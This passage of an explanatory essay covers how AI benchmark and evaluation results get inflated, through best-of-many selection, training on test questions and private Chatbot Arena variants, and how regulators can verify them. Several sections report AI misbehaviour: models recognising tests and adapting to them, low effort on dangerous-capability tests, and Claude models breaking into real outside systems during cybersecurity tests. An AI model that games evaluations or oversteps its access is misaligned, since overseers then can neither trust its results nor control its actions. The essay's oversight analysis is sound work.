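Most of these choices are sometimes legitimate. Counting a task as solved if any of five answers is correct is reasonable for a system that writes code, if the user can run all five programs and keep the one that works. An employer who gets five verdicts on an applicant can't test them that way. Leaving out unreadable files may be reasonable if the company tells customers that the tool doesn't handle them. These choices become a problem when the developer makes them after seeing how they affect the score.

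Test settings are the hardest choice for an outsider to check. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined the coding scores published with a week of major model releases in September. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was far behind. Marie doubted that ranking because developers often disclose very little about the prompts, the tools the model could use, or how they sampled its answers.

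Bias can also be unintentional, because people look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. Suppose the company asks its recruiters to reconsider the 50 applications on which the tool disagreed with them, and they change their minds about ten. The score rises from 95% to 96%, but nobody has reread the other 950, where the tool and the recruiters may sometimes have made the same mistake.

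### Fraud and ordinary selection

Fraud involves a false statement or a device built to deceive. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco warn in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI developers could do the same. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recounts an early AI case in which the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to support exaggerated marketing claims.

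In ordinary selective reporting, every reported number is true, but the missing results mislead the reader. For example, a company might test ten versions and report only the best one's score. Its engineers may sincerely believe that the best score is the most accurate.

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could therefore be genuine even though no single model had earned them all. LeCun was leaving to start a rival company and openly criticized Meta's management, but the admission also reflected badly on a company where he had held a senior post. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which quotes the same remark,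 describes benchmarks as an important marketing tool.

Regulators need to investigate and punish fraud, but they can better address selection with rules on what developers must report, since many of the people doing it see nothing wrong with it.

### Five attempts and ten versions

A tool with a true rate of 89% has a 17% chance of getting at least 900 of 1,000 cases right. If the company may draw five separate samples and submit whichever it likes, the chance that at least one reaches 900 is

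1 − 0.83^5, or about 60%.

With ten samples it is about 84%. The pass mark is the same, but the tool now usually passes a test it would usually have failed.

Choosing the version with the highest score has a similar effect. Suppose the company has ten versions of the tool, each with a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and tests each on its own sample of 1,000 applications. The standard error of each score, meaning its typical distance from the true rate, is 0.95 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the centre. The company will therefore report an accuracy of about 91.5%, on average, for a tool that is right 90% of the time.

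Two versions would add about half a point and fifty would add about two, so most of the gain comes from the first few. A confidence interval offers little protection. Each version's interval has roughly a 2.5% chance of lying wholly above that version's true rate, so the chance that at least one of the ten intervals does is about 22%.

Reporting only the best of several versions exaggerates performance much more when the test group is small. If ten versions each have a true sensitivity of 60% and are tested on 100 suitable applicants, the standard error of each result is 4.9 percentage points, and the best version will look about 7.5 points better than it is.

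These figures assume that each version is tested on a fresh sample. If the company tests all ten versions on the same 1,000 applications, the versions will tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, and the luckiest will lead by less. If some versions really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real and the rest is luck. Testing the winner again on new applications would separate the two, because the luck does not carry over to the new test.

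### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed study of this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public test that developers did not run themselves. On its website, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

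*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies could enter several unreleased variants of a model, see how each did and publish only the score of the one they released. The paper counted these variants in a random sample of contests from January to March 2025. Meta had 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 over the whole period, and academic laboratories had none.

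The researchers then entered two identical copies of a small model themselves. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

They also simulated the advantage for a family of models averaging 1,200 points, but their account of the result is inconsistent. In one passage, ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points. In another, twenty raise it by only about 50, although more variants should raise it more.

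LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers let the variants differ, a figure it said they had picked arbitrarily. By its own estimate, picking the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage fades as new users vote. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for.

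*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, points out that the simulation doesn't distinguish between a developer choosing a better variant and choosing one that scored well by luck. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

The two sides disagree less about the effect of luck than they appear to. In the experiment with identical copies, each score had a confidence interval of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. At that precision, the luckiest of 27 equally good models would score about 20 points above the average. LMArena's estimate of an 11-point gain from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which would require more votes. Neither figure supports a 100-point gain from luck alone. The experiments covered only two pairs of models, too few to show how large the advantage usually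 is.

LMArena's reply does not address the unpublished scores of withdrawn variants. The blogger Simon Willison had complained of the same omission in an earlier statement from the site. The scores would have helped outsiders judge how well each company builds models, and hiding them encourages companies to enter more variants.

Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena depends on the companies whose models it ranks. It agreed to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

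New votes are a good way to correct a score inflated by luck, but a self-test usually has no equivalent. The screening company tests once, chooses the best result and files it, with no new applications coming in to lower the score. The Arena case also shows that using an outside tester is not enough to prevent bias if the developer decides which results anyone sees.

### Training on test questions

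A model can memorise the answers to a test if the questions are in its training data. Suppose a chatbot safely answers 80% of new questions and every question it was trained on. If half of a 1,000-question test comes from its training data, it will safely answer all 500 of those questions and 400 of the 500 new ones, and so score 90% instead of 80%.

This can happen by accident, because developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that the training data included several standard benchmarks, and they mention similar contamination in Meta's Llama 2.

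Developers may also train on test questions deliberately. China's national standard, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, suggests that a developer use its bank of risk questions "to optimize the model" and then test again. This is sensible, because a company that finds its chatbot giving dangerous medical advice ought to fix it. But the clause includes no instruction to keep the questions used for the repair out of the retest. A higher score on the retest could therefore mean that the model has become safer, or only that it has learned to handle those particular questions.

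The developer can check whether training on test questions has inflated the model's score by splitting the question bank in half before training begins. It can then train on one half and test on the other, provided the second half contains no reworded copies of questions in the first. If the model scores 98% on the questions it trained on and 82% on the rest, the 82% is the better estimate of its safety.

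A developer can also tune a model to a kind of test without seeing the exact questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by a language model. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard differs from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to new prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the public ranking would shift by as much.

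This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide to what it was meant to track once people aim for it. Gasser and colleagues believe that all AI metrics will decay in this way, and they want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that it expires unless someone confirms that it still works. They add that a model may adapt to test conditions without anyone telling it to, since there is evidence that advanced models can recognise when they are being evaluated.

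That conclusion seems too strong for some tests. If an official draws the test cases at random from next month's real job applications, the company can prepare only by making the tool better at real job applications. Fixed, public question sets become unreliable much faster.

### What developers leave out

Selective reporting is difficult to measure because outsiders cannot see the results a company leaves out. *GardenBench* (2026), reviewing earlier research, notes that companies often publish their own evaluations selectively and that outsiders have obtained lower scores on some benchmarks than the companies reported.

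*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey, covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. For the 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported on, the researchers checked for the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Outsiders had given 16.6% of these settings, and developers had given none.

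When several organisations measured the same thing, their scores were more than 5% apart in 94 of 181 cases (52%). But the survey used that threshold for tests of every size, so some of the gaps may be chance, and others may come from honest differences in settings. Across all pairings with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed a gap that large. The survey is strong evidence that readers can't check most developers' scores, but weaker evidence that those scores are too high.

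*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological risks against a checklist and found that omissions varied considerably between companies. Many reports gave only basic information about how hard the testers had tried to draw out a model's abilities. Developers usually have an incentive to score high, but for a dangerous ability a low score is more reassuring, and a developer can get one by not trying very hard.

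### When a bad system is worth submitting

So far, this section has covered developers trying to make a given system look better. Economists have also studied an earlier decision, asking when a company benefits from submitting a system it knows to be bad.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, models approval as a game. A company knows whether its product is good, and the regulator doesn't. The regulator announces a test. The company then decides whether to pay for it, and sells the product if it passes. Call the chance that a bad product passes the false-pass rate. A company that cares only about its average profit will submit a bad product if

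false-pass rate × gain from approval > cost of testing.

Suppose approval of a bad screening tool would bring its developer $10 million, and the test costs $50,000. If a bad tool has a 5% chance of passing, submitting one brings in $500,000 on average, ten times the cost of the test. To make submitting a bad tool unprofitable, the regulator must keep that chance below $50,000 / $10 million, or 0.5%.

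*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how the value of approval affects which companies apply for it. In its example, a drug trial costs $10 million, and 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running a trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company makes $40 million on average, so it applies. With twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test is the same. Lowering the pass rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would make testing them unprofitable again.

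There is therefore no special reason to use the conventional 5% level. In a later version of the work, *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) calculates that for an average large drug trial, a level of about 15% would be enough to deter bad applications, because such trials are expensive. The screening tool in the example needs a level thirty times stricter, because its test is cheap compared with what approval is worth.

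To keep the false-pass rate below 0.5% for a tool with a true accuracy of 90%, the test must require 925 correct answers in 1,000. About 70% of tools with a true accuracy of 92% would then fail. With 2,500 cases and the same limit on false passes, four in five of those 92% tools would pass. The expense of labelling the extra applications would also make bluffing less attractive.

Tetenov's model assumes, rather pessimistically, that the supply of bad proposals is almost unlimited. A regulator can't easily check this, because companies that the test deters never apply. A regulator with a more optimistic view of applicants should set a somewhat less strict threshold. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies how the threshold changes both who applies and how many mistakes the regulator makes, and checks its model against data on drug approvals.

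Companies are also often unsure whether their product is good. Tetenov shows that the same rule can still work for them, but it can fail if success pays disproportionately well. In one example, a company believes its product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being good, and a good product would pay ten times as much as a useless one. On average, testing the product would make the company money but leave the public worse off. A start-up hoping for one enormous success may be in this position.

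### Why cheap self-tests weaken the deterrent

Tetenov's rule works only if the company pays the full cost before it sees any data and can prove to the regulator that it did. A drug trial roughly meets this condition, because it takes years and involves hospitals and patients. A self-test may not meet it, because the screening company can test in private, look at the score and file nothing if the score is too low.

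The company's decision then depends on the cost of one more attempt. Suppose it has spent $50,000 on building the test, and each further attempt costs $500. At a false-pass rate of 0.5%, it will need an average of 200 attempts to get a pass. That adds $100,000, which is still little compared with a gain of $10 million. To deter the company by the pass mark alone, the regulator would have to push the false-pass rate below $500 / $10 million, or one in 20,000.

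This assumes that each attempt is an independent draw. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same application, running it again on the same 1,000 will give the same result. Testing on new applications is expensive because recruiters have to label them. Trying new prompts, thresholds and versions on the old applications costs almost nothing. Each of these attempts is less independent than a test on new applications would be, but the company can make hundreds of them.

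Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, ask when a regulator should demand stronger evidence from someone who has run many tests. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of tests, no correction is necessary, because the expense already discourages running more tests just to get a favorable result. If all the costs are fixed and extra tests are free, the regulator should divide the permitted error among the tests, as it would for separate tests of each risk. A company with five free attempts would then need about 922 correct answers in 1,000, instead of 916, to prove a 90% rate.

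The regulator can do this only if it knows the number of attempts. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, McCloskey and Michaillat suggest getting around this problem in scientific research by setting the threshold high enough to allow for the selective reporting that researchers will probably do anyway. A regulator could do the same, but a higher threshold would penalise a company that tested only once.

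### Fines and the chance of detection

A fine can restore the deterrent when testing is cheap. Suppose a company keeps what it earns from a bad system, but pays a fine if the regulator later discovers the problem. It will submit the system if

false-pass rate × (gain − chance of detection × fine) > cost of testing.

As the cost of an attempt approaches zero, the expected fine must equal the whole gain. For a $10 million gain, the fine must be about $50 million if the chance of detection is 20%, or $12.5 million if it is 80%.

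Raising the chance of detection is often more practical than raising the fine. A company with $5 million in assets can't pay $50 million, so a larger fine won't deter it any further. Early detection also reduces the gain. If the company would earn the $10 million evenly over five years but the regulator withdraws the tool after one, it earns only $2 million.

A screening tool's mistakes are hard to detect because rejected applicants rarely learn of them. It is also hard to prove that a company knew its tool was bad. A regulator can more easily prove that a company broke a rule against hiding test runs, because company records can show that a run took place regardless of what anyone believed about the tool.

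### Registering the plan and reporting every run

A developer can make its result easier to believe by committing to a test plan before it sees the score. In advance registration, it files the written plan with someone else, such as the regulator or a public registry. The screening company's plan would name version 3.2 and its settings, define the applicants, and fix the metric, the pass mark, the number of cases and the grounds for excluding any. The company could still depart from the plan, but it would have to report and explain the change.

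Registering a test plan in advance is still rare in AI. Reuel and colleagues' format has a field for a link to a registered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* recommends a modest version for dangerous abilities, in which developers would announce in advance some of the results that would count as a substantial increase in risk. A company could not then decide, after seeing one of those results, that it didn't matter.

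Reporting every run is equally important. If the company whose tool has a true rate of 89% may submit the best of its five samples of 1,000, it has about a 60% chance of showing at least 90%. If it must report all five and combine them, the chance falls to about 1%, because luck affects the result much less with 5,000 cases. Singh and colleagues want the same rule for Chatbot Arena, where developers could not withdraw scores and would face a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

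A company with ten versions can still choose the best. It can compare them on one set of applications, then test the winner once on a second set. If all ten were equally good, the winner's expected score on the second set is 90% again. The recruiters would have to read another 1,000 applications.

Fixing the number of cases in advance can mean testing more than necessary, because a very good or very bad system may be identifiable early. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study rules that deter bad applicants even when the applicant decides when to stop testing. The rules rely on an e-process, which is a running score of the evidence. For a bad system, the score's expected value is at most 1 no matter when the applicant stops.

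One such score for a 90% pass mark works like this:

1. Start at 1.
2. Multiply by 0.93/0.90 for each correct answer and by 0.07/0.10 for each wrong one.
3. Pass the system if the score reaches 200.

At a true rate of exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.90 × (0.93/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.07/0.10), which is 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. The score of a system with a true rate of 90% or less therefore has at most a 1 in 200 chance (0.5%) of ever reaching 200, however often the company checks it. A system with a true rate of 95% would need roughly 400 cases on average to reach 200, and one at 93% would need roughly 960. The 0.5% limit no longer holds if the company can discard a bad run and restart the score at 1.

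Registering a test plan leaves a similar loophole. A company could run the test in secret, find the settings that pass, and only then register a plan to use them. It can close the loophole by letting someone else draw the test cases after it files the plan, so that it can't try out settings on those cases beforehand.

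## How a regulator can check a developer's result

A registered test plan is useful only if someone can tell whether the developer followed it. An official who doubts a result can check it in six ways, listed here in rough order of cost. A sealed test set consists of cases the developer has not seen.

| Check | Access the official needs | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
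| Read the file | The technical file | Impossible or inconsistent figures, gaps in the argument | Whether the records are true and complete |
| Recompute the score | The system's output and the reference label for every case | Miscounts, a flattering choice of metric | Invented outputs, runs the developer left out |
| Rerun the test | The exact version, the test cases and the settings | Invented outputs | An easy test set, training on the test cases, discarded runs |
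| Run a sealed test set | A working copy or an account, and new labelled cases | Tuning to known cases, picking the best of many scores | Poor labels, cases unlike real use, a special version made for the test |
| Commission an independent test | The system, the staff and internal records | The developer's control over what the test measures | The tester's own interests, later changes to the system |
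| Monitor the system in use | Logs and outcomes from the organisations using it | Unnoticed decline, failures that appear only in practice | Harm done before anyone notices, errors that nobody records |

The law may limit which checks on this list an official can carry out. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, authorities can obtain a developer's documentation and its training and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements and their other checks have not been enough to determine this.

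### Reading the file

An official can catch some errors with a calculator. If the screening company reported a sensitivity of 62.5% on 100 suitable applicants, it would have made a mistake, because no whole number of people out of 100 gives 62.5%. If it reported 60% sensitivity, 97% specificity and 95% accuracy for a pool in which one applicant in ten was suitable, the accuracy figure would be inconsistent with the other two, which give an accuracy of 93.3%.

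A careful reader can also judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developer did not intend. The report numbers the claims in this argument, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

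Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

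The reviewers could tell from reading alone that a believable conclusion had a weak argument behind it. This matters to a regulator because an approval that depends on a model's limited abilities may not hold for the next model. The reviewers would have needed the models and the logs to determine whether the models were hiding abilities or whether the monitoring had missed incidents.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on another part of Anthropic's previous report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with that claim but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

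A regulator who reads a developer's documents can also question its staff with little extra effort. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on written answers and interviews with staff as well as the unredacted report. An official could ask the screening company's engineers how many versions they tested before version 3.2 and compare their answers with the file.

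It also matters whether an official reads the public or the private version of a developer's report. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was not false, but it hid how close to two the company thought the factor was.

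METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on that private report and extensive other internal data. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check whether the evidence supports them. A regulator should insist on seeing the unredacted evidence and decide separately what the public may see.

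### Recomputing the score from raw outputs

For this check, the official asks for a table with one row per case, giving the tool's output, the reference label, the date and the version. Anyone with a spreadsheet can then recount the 950 matches. They can also calculate figures the company chose not to report, such as sensitivity for women or for each employer. Gaps in the case numbering may show that the company left cases out.

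If the company invented some of the outputs, recounting them will give the same false score. To detect this, the official can compare a random sample of rows with the original applications and run the tool on those applications. Suppose the company changed 50 of the 1,000 outputs from wrong to right. A random sample of 60 rows would include at least one altered row about 96% of the time, and running the tool would expose it. The company must not know in advance which rows the official will choose.

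Recomputing also depends on having all the records, and a developer may not know that some are missing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts.

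Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

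The fourth incident was discovered because Anthropic had to assemble its records for an outsider, though nothing suggests the company had hidden it. A request for raw data can therefore be useful even before the regulator opens the files. But Anthropic did the wider search itself, partly with its own model, and an outsider would need to sample the transcripts to estimate how much that search missed.

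### Rerunning the developer's test

To rerun the test, an official needs the same version of the tool, the same cases and the same settings. If the developer reported 950 matches on 1,000 cases, a tool that always gives the same answer to the same application should produce exactly 950 again. A language model may answer differently each time, so its score can vary a little. A difference of more than about two percentage points from the original 95% would be hard to explain by chance.

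The official also has to know that the tested version is the one on sale. If customers install the software themselves, the official can compare hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. If the hash of the tested copy matches the hash of an employer's copy, the two files are the same.

A matching rerun shows that the tool gets 950 of these 1,000 cases right, but not that the company chose and used those cases fairly. To look for signs that the tool was trained on the test, an official can make small changes to the cases, such as new names and a different layout. A large fall in the score would suggest that the tool had learned the particular applications, although it might also mean that the tool works badly on unfamiliar layouts.

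### Sealed test sets and the NIST face recognition tests

A sealed test set keeps a developer from tuning its system to known cases, as do the questions Chinese officials put to chatbots before release. It also keeps the developer from running the test repeatedly in private and reporting the best score. The best-known ongoing example is NIST's test of face recognition software, which has run since 2000 and accepted entries continuously since 2017. NIST called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023, when it split the work into two programmes and named the recognition part the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

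The test of one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photos show the same person, works like this:

1. A developer sends NIST its software as a compiled program that follows a fixed interface. NIST doesn't see the source code, and the developer doesn't see the photos.
2. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using government photos that include visa pictures, police mugshots and pictures taken at border crossings.
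3. The program gives each pair of photos a similarity score. NIST works out the threshold at which the program would wrongly match different people at a chosen rate, for example once in a million comparisons.
4. At that threshold, NIST counts how often the program fails to match two photos of the same person, and publishes the result under the developer's name.

Because NIST fixes the false match rate for everyone, developers can't choose a convenient threshold, and buyers can compare products directly. NIST also limits how often each developer can enter, so nobody can submit hundreds of versions and use the scores to learn about the hidden photos.

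A government agency can also collect far more data than most developers. For its 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested 189 programs from 99 developers on about 18 million photos of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one matching, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the program. Some programs developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. The screening company's test of 50 men and 50 women was too small to reveal differences in such rare errors.

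Like any test results, NIST's still need to be validated. Software that does well on visa photos may do badly on images from a shop's ceiling camera. Developers take part voluntarily and may submit a program that differs from the one they sell. NIST measures performance and does not approve products.

A regulator could build a similar test for recruitment software, although it would first need permission to use people's applications. If two recruiters each spent ten minutes on every one of 2,000 recent nursing applications, the work would take about 670 hours. With ten companies entering, that would be about 67 hours per company, probably less than each would spend building a good test set on its own. The regulator would have to replace cases regularly, because every published score reveals something about the set.

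### Proving which model gave an answer

NIST can run face recognition programs on its own computers because developers hand them over. The developer of a large language model is much less likely to hand over its weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's answers. An official would normally have to use an account to send questions to a model running on the developer's machines. The developer could then route those questions to a better model than the one its customers use.

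Cryptography can prevent that substitution. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company StarkWare. The developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a mathematical proof that the model with those weights produced it. The regulator checks the proof with a separate program, without seeing the weights.

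*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the current figures for time and computation. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion at a time. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes, once per model. One H100, a widely used AI chip, then proves about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second. Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds.

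At those speeds, proving 1,000 such requests would take one chip about 2.6 hours, and checking them would take the regulator just under five hours. That is practical for a test but not for everyday use, because a company that runs its service on 1,000 chips would need about 72,000 to prove every answer. Customers could still ask for proofs of a few random answers to check whether they were getting the same sealed model as the regulator.

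The team wrote one of the prototype's two checking programs in the proof language Lean and proved mathematically that it accepts only valid statements. But the team does not guarantee that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Secure hardware is an alternative that needs less computation. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. When software loads there, the chip calculates its hash and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer, so an outsider can confirm which model was running. Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing, reported in 2024 that the protection slowed typical language-model requests on an H100 by less than 7%.

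The regulator then has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the secret keys from such systems using less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the server. A developer running its own test has that access, so the protected machine would have to be kept in someone else's building.

Neither method shows whether the test was a good one. A chatbot that had memorised every question would get a perfect score, with a valid proof for each answer. The proofs would also be valid if the recruiters' labels were wrong, the questions were trivial or the developer had left out 20 worse runs. The developer also sees any question that its machines process in the ordinary way, so a sealed set of questions may be usable only once.

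### The case for outside auditors

In the checks so far, the official mostly measures the system the company submits. An independent tester can also examine how the company works. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a procedure that combines interviews with an examination of data, models and test results. They interview everyone from managers to the people a system affects, and rate each stage of development against a list of good practices. They tried the procedure on a large private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They also interviewed six experts about it. This is early evidence that the method is usable, but the study did not test whether systems with better ratings do less harm.

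The paper counts anyone outside the team that builds and runs a system as a third party. That would include a colleague from another department, whom ISO/IEC would call a first party.

Brundage and colleagues make the broadest case for outside auditors, though only for companies at the frontier of AI. They point out that developers largely control the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released. They argue that developers could show secrets to AI auditors under strict terms, as companies already do with financial auditors and potential buyers.

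The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of different depths. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system.

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
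- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels would help an official who receives an audit report, since "audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week of reading to months of work inside the company. They also imply that no audit available today can rule out a determined attempt to deceive the auditor.

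Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI's funders include current and former staff of frontier AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which also employs two of the paper's contributors. Brundage suggested to Fortune that large customers, insurers or investors might require audits even if no law did. An insurance business would benefit from such requirements, which is a reason to treat the paper's recommendations with caution. However, its description of developers' control over access is easy to confirm from METR's accounts of its own reviews.

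### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

Some proposals would have a government license private bodies, called "independent verification organizations", to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such bodies. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, LawAI argues that because developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers would compete for business and have a financial reason to be lenient.

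*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the scheme and has drafted model legislation for it, points out that government would set the required outcomes and license the verifiers. The builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard would therefore be separate. This would prevent a developer from setting its own standard, but the developer could still look for the licensed verifier most likely to pass it.

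Brundage and colleagues accept that paying auditors creates a problem. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, contracts to use standard terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. Accreditation helps only if its criteria cover independence, and the published criteria for Singapore's testers do not.

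Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment in 2013 in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random rechecks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. An AI audit takes more judgement than a pollution reading, which leaves more room for leniency.

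A regulator could copy this arrangement without waiting for a new profession to develop. It could charge every developer a fee, assign each one a tester, and recheck a few tests each year.

LawAI prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Insurance should work best for harms that lead to large claims. It would do little for wrongly rejected job applicants, who seldom know they have grounds to sue.

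Factors other than payment can also threaten an evaluator's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges was responding to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Amodei compared this arrangement to regulators placing supervisors in banks.

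Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, because a bank can't send its supervisor away. But the criticism is less convincing as a reason to ignore METR's findings, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public and, in the November assessment, had the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions. Still, an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can lose its access after one harsh report. Similarly, in Adan and colleagues' study of twelve African evaluation projects, those that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. A regulator can secure evaluators' access by making it a legal condition of selling the system.

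### Monitoring the system in use

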